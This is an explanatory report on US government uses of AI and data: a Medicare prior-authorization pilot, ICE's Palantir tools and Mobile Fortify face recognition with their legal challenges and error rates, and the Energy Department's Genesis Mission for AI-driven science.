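According to the billing software company TELCOR, Democrats in Congress asked CMS in June for data on decisions and waiting times in each state, complaining that it had released no comprehensive data. Official totals for requests, refusals, successful appeals and savings still do not appear to be public, and neither do the results of the audits that feed into the quality scores. CMS may well have some of these figures by now, because its rules allowed it to begin settling payments for the first quarter in late July and for the second in late October.

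CMS must calculate averted spending to pay the companies, but the payment process doesn't require it to find out what happened to patients who gave up after a refusal. It could find out fairly cheaply. If independent clinicians reviewed 400 randomly chosen refusals and found that 13% were wrong, they could estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. Following the same patients for a year would show how many got worse or needed more expensive care.

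Congress may decide the pilot's future before it has that evidence. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before starting it, although the health department had argued that the plan was only guidance. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the spending bill containing it stalled. In July, a motion to take up a repeal failed in the Senate, 46–50. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. CMS has said it may add services and regions, and a 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among the possibilities. A three-day wait for approval could be far more harmful for those services than for most of the ones now in the pilot.

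## Immigration enforcement and the joining of federal records

CMS also oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 2025 it began sharing Medicaid records with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds, detains and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. ICE wanted to use the addresses patients had given to get medical care to locate people it might deport. ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as is Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which guards the borders and screens travellers.

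The Medicaid transfers were part of a wider change. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, which he presented as a way to find waste and fraud.

### How linked records locate a person

Suppose ICE has a ten-year-old deportation order with a name, a date of birth and an outdated address. A tax or Medicaid file may contain a newer address. Vehicle registrations can link that address to a licence plate, and roadside plate readers can show where the car goes on weekday mornings. Location data collected by phone apps and sold by brokers can show which phones spend the night at the address.

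Officers could always trace a few people by hand. In 2025 ICE asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. If an officer needed two hours to trace each one, the work would take 2.56 million hours, or about 1,280 officers working full time for a year. Software removes most of that labour, so the work involves far fewer people who might object to a search.

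AI helps at several points. Matching programs estimate whether "José García López" in one file is the same person as "Jose Garcia" in another. Language models read documents with no fixed format, such as arrest records. Other software ranks the results or compares faces. Only reading documents needs anything like a frontier model, and most of the rest is older technology.

Each link can also be wrong. If three links in a chain are each right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 86% of the time. But keeping records apart also causes mistakes, as with the unseen note about the school in Minab. In immigration enforcement, a current address can keep officers from raiding a person's old home, where someone else now lives.

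### Palantir's tools for ICE

Palantir, which also builds the Maven Smart System, has supplied ICE's case-management software since 2014. Investigators use it to keep files on people and cases and link them to other records. In April 2025 ICE awarded the company $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, which is meant to help officials choose whom to deport and track who has left.

A newer Palantir tool, Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), uses commercial language models to extract addresses from arrest records and warrants. ICE began using it in June 2025, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. Officers then decide which leads are worth pursuing and share them with other offices.

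Drawing on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, the news site 404 Media described a broader tool in January 2026. Its report, quoted by EFF, says ELITE shows potential targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the address. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could be living. The two descriptions are compatible if the inventory covers only the part of ELITE that uses language models.

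ICE decided that ELITE is not a high-impact use of AI because its output is not the "principal basis" for an enforcement decision. That is reasonable for copying an address out of a warrant but less convincing for the whole tool, since a user guide quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre describes ELITE as a tool for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". An officer may check every lead and still go only to the houses the software put on the map. ICE would have found it harder to exclude ELITE under the broader Biden-era test.

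ICE also uses Palantir software to help staff sort submissions to its tip line quickly. The Washington Post's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government* reports that the software summarises and categorises each tip, whatever its language. The newspaper counted 151 AI uses related to immigration or the border in DHS's inventory.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE has used since May 2025 to identify people in the street. An officer photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document. The app sends the images to CBP, whose software searches government databases and returns possible matches with biographical details. These can include an immigration judge's decisions and whether the person has a deportation order, according to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that supports immigrants. DHS lists the Japanese company NEC as the supplier of the software.

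| Tool | What it takes in | What it returns | What officers do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case management | Investigators' files and linked records | A combined file on a person or case | Build an investigation |
| ELITE | Addresses from government databases, arrest records and warrants | A map, dossiers and scored addresses | Choose leads and plan operations |
| Tip-line software | Tips in any language | A summary and category | Decide which tips to follow up |
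| Mobile Fortify | Faces, fingerprints and identity documents | Possible matches and biographical details | Identify a person and check immigration status |

A leaked email told deportation officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), citing DHS's privacy analysis, reports that people cannot refuse a scan and that DHS keeps the images for 15 years, including those of citizens.

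DHS classifies Mobile Fortify as high-impact. Its 2025 inventory listed the app as in use while testing, the impact assessment, independent review and an appeal process were all still "in progress". The inventory shows that officers were using the app for months before ICE had finished checking it. This is not evidence that ICE broke the rule, because the White House budget office had given agencies until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place. There appears to be no public record of whether ICE has since finished.

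### False matches

Even an accurate tool can produce many wrong matches when few of the people scanned are wanted. Suppose officers scan 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are wanted, with a tool that correctly matches 99% of those people and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else. It correctly matches 990 people and wrongly matches 990 of the other 99,000, so half of its matches are wrong.

These rates are assumptions, because DHS has not published the app's error rates in the field. The table shows how much the result depends on them.

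| People sought among 100,000 scanned | Wrong-match rate | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 99 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 999 | 91% |

An officer who scans one man at the address on a warrant is closer to the top row, while officers who use the same app to scan everyone in a car park are closer to the bottom row.

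The chance of a wrong match also grows with the size of the database. Mobile Fortify draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If a photograph had a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly matching any other person's image, a search of all 1.2 billion images would have about a 70% chance of producing at least one wrong match for someone who was not in the database. The real risk may be much lower, since a search may cover fewer images and many of the images show the same people.

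A second check can remove most of these errors. If officers also compared fingerprints, and that check wrongly confirmed one person in 1,000, only about one of the 990 wrong matches would remain. But ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Such a policy encourages automation bias and gives officers who follow it little reason to make a second check.

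### Known errors and claimed benefits

404 Media reported on a woman held in custody after an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025. According to a CBP official's testimony, officers scanned her face and the app returned two different names, both wrong. Her case disproves the claim that a match is definitive, though a single case cannot establish an error rate.

ProPublica found that immigration agents had held more than 170 US citizens by October 2025. Software should not be blamed for most of those cases, because agents also stopped people based on where they were or how they looked. According to Biometric Update, Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026, alleging that it had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times, often without any specific reason to suspect the person. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) describes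 a video of Border Patrol agents using face recognition on teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois.

The number of scans may rise considerably. In June, Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reported that ICE plans to offer its face recognition to thousands of local police officers.

DHS says that such technology helps it arrest gang members, child sex offenders and murderers while respecting civil liberties. It claimed more than 600,000 deportations by December 2025. But it has not published how many arrests began with an ELITE lead or a face match, or how many people officers released after a mistaken lead or match. According to the inventory, the tools save time, but it gives no figure. They may well save time, since extracting addresses from thousands of warrants is slow work, but deportation totals cannot show this because the administration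 also hired more agents and changed whom they could arrest.

An officer's power to arrest someone after a match is limited. In February 2026 a federal judge ordered immigration agents in Oregon to stop making arrests without a warrant unless the person was likely to escape (Associated Press, *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape*, 2026). The government has appealed (Yoder, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, 2026).

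### Tax and health records in court

Congress tightened the secrecy of tax records after the Watergate scandal. One exception lets the IRS give a taxpayer's address to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in a non-tax criminal investigation. They must ask in writing and supply the taxpayer's name and address. Overstaying a visa is usually a civil violation, but entering the country illegally or wilfully staying after a final deportation order can be a crime.

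In April 2025 the IRS and DHS signed an agreement on using this exception. According to the D.C. Circuit (2026), it required the IRS to review each request for completeness and validity. But the bulk procedure the IRS then built usually released an address if the name and taxpayer number matched and ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number. The number did not have to be a real ZIP code, and some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address".

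The IRS returned 47,289 addresses, about 3.7% of those requested. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that a single ICE employee received them all. The IRS later estimated that ICE had supplied an incomplete address for less than 5% of these people, or fewer than about 2,400.

Two D.C. Circuit rulings are compatible, although they seem to conflict. In February 2026 the court refused to block the agreement, because the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses when a request is valid. On September 8 a different panel upheld an order against the bulk procedure, because ICE had not been required to supply real addresses and the IRS had not limited the data to officials working on each case.

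The administration complained that this would hinder law enforcement. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the complaint "a gripe with Congress, not the court" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). More accurate matching software would not have made the procedure lawful, because the law requires a separate justification for each person and the IRS had automated the release of addresses without checking for one.

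In Massachusetts, another judge barred ICE and DHS in February from using the addresses they had already received. The government has appealed that order too.

The Medicaid case shows how hard it is to take data back. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in December 2025 that health officials could give ICE basic details, such as addresses, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. In January they sent a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes what followed:

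- ICE passed the file to Palantir.
- Chhabria paused the sharing of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement in late May.
- Health officials accidentally sent ICE the same file again, while trying to share data from other states.
- ICE deleted it, then found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January file.

An ICE official told the court that the agency could not be certain it had found every version. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the data. Officials said ICE had not used the second copy for law enforcement. Even if all of this is true, it is much easier for a judge to stop a transfer than for anyone to prove that no copy remains. In September, Judge Chhabria told the government and 22 states to agree on how far his order should reach, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

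Not every challenge has succeeded. A New York judge refused to block a plan to share data on recipients of other federal aid because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

### The Privacy Act and bought data

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the general law on federal records about people. An agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or presidential order. It must publish a notice describing each system of records and give the public 30 days to comment before using the records in a new way. It may not record how someone uses First Amendment rights, such as speech and assembly, unless the record is "pertinent to" authorised law enforcement.

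The Privacy Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so most of the people ICE is looking for cannot rely on it. It also lets agencies share records for "routine uses" that they announce in advance and often describe broadly.

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, leaves another gap for personal data that the government buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past location records from a phone company. Federal agencies have argued that the ruling does not cover data that brokers sell to anyone willing to pay, and the Court does not appear to have settled the question. In 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it.

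The agencies rightly say that advertisers can buy the same records, but advertisers cannot arrest anyone or combine the records with tax and health files. The profiles that agencies create by combining them are close to what Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance was meant to prevent.

No comprehensive federal law covers the government's use of face recognition, according to Reason's *Facial Recognition*. Agents need a reason to detain someone, but courts have traditionally allowed police to look at a face in public. Courts have not yet clearly decided whether comparing that face with a vast database is legally different.

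### Use on drivers, voters and observers

Critics fear that the government will use these systems against other groups. This would be technically easy because the databases already contain citizens' passport photographs, tax files and travel records. Once officials have linked the records, they can search for a different group by writing a new query, and they need to collect little new data.

Officials have extended some of these tools beyond immigration. Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and send the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime, according to a 404 Media investigation quoted in Cushing's *border patrol* (2026). DHS also upgraded a database for checking citizenship so that officials could use it on voters. The Supreme Court let officials resume using it before the midterm elections (Law360's *Supreme Court Revives DHS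 Voter Citizenship Database*). In October a federal judge in Washington struck down a related Justice Department policy of collecting states' unredacted voter files to check against immigration databases, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*.

The evidence on protesters and people who film immigration agents is more mixed. Bloomberg reported that agents had used face recognition on American protesters. In February 2025, DHS took a directive off its website that had barred officials from using the technology to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. Court records from a Maine lawsuit show how ICE's records on a person can reach CBP's border screening, according to Kimery (2026) in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*.

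Other claims are still allegations. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in July with three women who had observed agents, accuses DHS of a secret policy of recording peaceful observers and punishing them. One alleged punishment is the loss of Trusted Traveler status, which gives people faster airport screening. The complaint quotes a memo, first reported by CNN, that told agents to collect images, licence plates and identifications of "agitators, protestors, etc." It also repeats the Maine plaintiffs' claim that agents told observers they would be added to a database of "domestic terrorists".

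DHS has denied having such a database. It says it monitors and investigates threats, assaults and obstruction of its officers, which are crimes. The Privacy Act's exception for law enforcement would probably cover a record of someone who had blocked agents' vehicle, but it is a much weaker defence for keeping a file on someone who only filmed from a public street. Officials have also used the word "terrorist" loosely. According to EPIC, federal agents killed Alex Pretti, an observer, in January 2026, and the homeland security secretary called him a domestic terrorist within hours.

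No public evidence shows that the government has used ELITE to track its political opponents across the country, but it has pressured critics in other ways. In November it settled a lawsuit over its demands that Apple remove Eyes Up, an app for tracking ICE activity, after a judge found that the demands had probably violated the First Amendment (AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026)).

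EPIC adds that CBP's main screening system typically keeps records for 15 years, or 75 years if DHS considers the person a watchlist match. A file that an agent opens on an observer today could therefore still be available to a government several elections from now, whatever its policy on protesters.

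## The Genesis Mission and AI in public science

On November 24, 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, research data and laboratory equipment through a shared AI platform. The programme, called the Genesis Mission, is meant to double the productivity of American research in ten years, which would require growth of about 7% a year.

The department has 17 national laboratories. Their work ranges from particle physics to the electricity grid, and three work mainly on nuclear weapons. Scientists at the laboratories can use frontier models to read papers or write code. But IFP, a science policy think tank, notes that many of the programme's problems will need specialised models trained on data such as nuclear cleanup records.

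### Goals and deadlines

The order, which the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) reproduces, gave the energy secretary six deadlines.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 23 | Send the White House at least 20 problems to work on | The department published 26 on February 12 |
| February 22 | Identify available computers | No clear confirmation |
| March 24 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more | No clear confirmation |
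| July 22 | Review the laboratories' robotic equipment | No clear confirmation |
| August 21 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem | Officials announced a demonstration on June 24 |
| November 24 | Report to the president | The order does not require publication |

The January deadline was for sending the list to the White House, so the department may have met it even though it published the list later. It probably met the August deadline too, if the vehicle it demonstrated in June counts as work on one of the 26 problems. That deadline was easy to meet, because the secretary only had to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, and only if money was available.

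Most of the 26 problems come from research already under way at the laboratories. The problems include fusion power, the electricity grid, critical minerals, water supply, quantum computing and nuclear weapons. For nuclear reactors, the department wants to halve schedules and cut operating costs by more than half, but not every problem has such a clear target. Trump's order compares the programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal and recommends choosing fewer than 26 problems.

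According to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the programme, wants quantum computers that are not error-prone by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade.

### Money and partners

An executive order cannot provide new money, so the department started with existing funds. In December 2025 it announced $320 million in awards, largely to national laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. It then offered $293 million for work on the listed problems. By October 2026 it had chosen 297 projects, including 12 large ones that will share $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

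About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the programme, and companies a further $2.5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Much of the companies' commitment is computing time and access to models. They presumably value these at their own prices, so providing them may cost well below $2.5 billion.

Congress has not agreed to pay for a large expansion. The White House requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under the temporary spending law that expires on December 11.

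The first company partners included Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, according to a list reprinted by Certrec, a compliance firm for the energy industry. The list also included Anthropic, whose products Trump told agencies to stop using about two months later.

### One project, from design to flight

The clearest published result so far is Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle. NNSA (2026), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, calls it the platform's "first tangible demonstration". The work went roughly as follows:

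1. **Data.** Engineers designing such a vehicle need examples of how different shapes and materials behave, usually from earlier tests and computer simulations. NNSA has not said which data it used.
2. **Model.** The team used AI and two supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan, to design the vehicle. NNSA's announcement does not describe the model.
3. **Manufacture.** The team made the vehicle with additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, which builds up parts in layers and needs fewer special tools.
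4. **Experiment.** In May 2026 scientists carried out two flight tests, dropping the vehicle from 32,000 feet over an Army test site in Utah.
5. **Result.** NNSA called both tests successful and plans to use the data to improve later designs. It says the product was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing.

AI usually changes the design stage most. Suppose a full simulation of one shape takes 10 hours of computer time. Simulating 100,000 shapes would take a million hours. Engineers could instead simulate 200 shapes, which takes 2,000 hours, and train a model on the results. If the model takes one second to estimate a shape's performance, it can evaluate all 100,000 in about 28 hours. The engineers would still run full simulations of the few shapes the model rates highest, because its estimates may be wrong.

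NNSA has not said whether its team worked this way, and its figures do not show how much AI contributed. It compared Aires Tide with traditional manufacturing, so 3D printing could account for much of the saving. A fairer test would compare the project with one that used the same printers and supercomputers but no AI. NNSA also gave only ratios, not the cost in dollars or the time in months.

### From discovery to economic growth

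Research adds to economic growth only after several further steps. Once scientists make a discovery, they or others test whether it works safely. Companies then learn to manufacture it at a reasonable price, and customers gradually adopt it, which economists call diffusion. If a new process cuts a factory's costs by 10% but only 5% of equally large factories use it, the industry's average costs fall by 0.5%.

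A successful case shows how long this can take. In 1971 Brookhaven National Laboratory began a public collection of protein structures, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's shape. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The model can save biologists months of work on a protein, but a drug company that uses its predictions still has to run clinical trials.

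Suppose a project takes 10 years: 2 for discovery, 4 for testing, and 4 for manufacture and diffusion. If AI makes discovery five times faster, that stage takes 0.4 years and the whole project takes 8.4.

| Change | Discovery | Testing | Manufacture and diffusion | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Discovery five times faster | 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 8.4 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
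| Testing 40% shorter | 2 | 2.4 | 4 | 8.4 |
| Discovery five times faster, everything else twice as fast | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 |

Even if discovery were instant, 8 of the 10 years would remain. Shortening the tests by 40% would save as much time as making discovery five times faster.

However, the example leaves out that AI may also find better candidates. If one in ten candidates passes its tests today and AI raises that to one in five, the same laboratories will produce twice as many successes without testing any faster.

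### Whether the bottleneck is moving

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% of them and shrunk for about 25%.

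The survey gives only moderate support to the claim that faster discovery moves the bottleneck to later stages, since more than half of the scientists did not report such a move. A growing backlog could also mean that money for experiments had run short. The survey relied on scientists' own estimates, and its leaders work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

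Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it this way. Software can check a formal mathematical proof, but biologists have to test a predicted protein function in a living system. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds automated research systems, told Hall that so far robots can mostly do only certain kinds of chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

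An OpenAI study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), also found that scientists use AI mainly away from the laboratory bench. It analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, and reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Nearly all survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

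The Genesis Mission could help with later stages if it also speeds up experiments, and it would then do more for growth than a programme that mostly produced more hypotheses. Trump's order includes robotic laboratories in the platform, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with the company Ginkgo Bioworks on an automated laboratory for microbes that live without oxygen.

### Objections and replies

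Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that critics find the programme's goals hard to reconcile with cuts to federal science agencies. The White House, for example, proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half for fiscal year 2026, though Congress refused. Losing laboratory staff would be especially harmful if experiments are already the bottleneck. IFP also thinks the programme needs strong managers and full-time staff who understand partnerships with companies.

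A related worry is that the programme takes money from other research. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. But IFP found that most of the early money came from the department's regular budget, so some of it could otherwise have gone to other research. The first two rounds of funding, $320 million and $293 million, together equal about 8% of one year's budget for the department's Office of Science. That is too little to cause severe shortages across all other research, though a small field could still lose funding. IFP wants the department to keep funding basic research outside the 26 problems, partly because some fields lack the data that AI needs.

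Universities had little part in the programme at first. In July 2026, the consortium through which partners contribute still consisted of national laboratories, nuclear security sites, companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, and the Department of Energy (2026) said it was only then extending the effort to academic institutions. Project awards that month gave universities a much larger role. They led 168 of the 278 projects chosen, and winners get access to the platform's models and supercomputers, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The awards do less for universities that did not win, many of which presumably have the least computing power of their own.

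Companies may also gain too much influence over public data. Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, reports that companies contribute in the hope of later revenue. IFP says consortium members get access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure in return. A laboratory that builds its work around one company's donated model could find that model as hard to replace as the military found Claude.

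Supporters can answer that companies have far more computing power than the government, so public scientists would fall behind without them. The order requires rules on data access, licensing and ownership of inventions, and directs the department to "maximize public benefit". Officials have also asked for advice on building open-weight models, which laboratories could keep using if a supplier left (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). AlphaFold shows that such arrangements can serve the public, since Google DeepMind published its predictions free of charge, but the company chose to do so.

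The programme's national security work is a further concern. The problems it aims to solve include producing more and better nuclear weapons, and its first demonstration came from the nuclear weapons agency. Nearly all of the government's AI contract money already goes to the Defense Department, leaving little for civilian research. The national laboratories have always done both civilian and weapons research, and weapons money paid for many of their best computers. But other scientists cannot check classified results and companies cannot build on them, so secret projects will probably add less to growth. Faster research can also make dangerous discoveries easier. LawAI, a legal research organisation, sees the programme as a chance to modernise oversight of research that could be used for harm.

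### Evidence of economic benefit

The Department of Energy's own account of the programme's first year mostly describes building capabilities and partnerships. Counts of projects, partners and donated computing time measure the programme's inputs rather than its results. Confirmed discoveries would be better evidence of results, followed by licences, products on sale and lower costs for their users.

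Savings could appear within a few years where AI improves something that already exists, such as how a company runs a reactor, because there is little left to discover or manufacture. New technologies will take longer. If a project chosen in July 2026 followed the 8.4-year example, it would reach the end of diffusion around December 2034 instead of July 2036. Fusion may take longer still, because even Gil's target for commercially viable plants is the 2030s.

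The history of computers suggests that AI's benefits to science may be slow to arrive. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that computers spread in the 1980s, but productivity gains arrived only in the late 1990s, after organisations had changed how they worked. AI may spread faster, but laboratories, regulators and factories would still have to adapt.

The programme's project awards drew more applications than any other funding call in the department's history, and officials could use them to test the programme. They could follow the teams that narrowly won and those that narrowly lost, and count the confirmed results and products from each group. The two groups were probably about equally good beforehand, so a lasting difference would suggest that the awards had helped. Because winners also received money, officials would need a third group with ordinary grants of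 similar size to tell how much of the difference came from AI. National growth figures will be a poor test because too many other things affect them.
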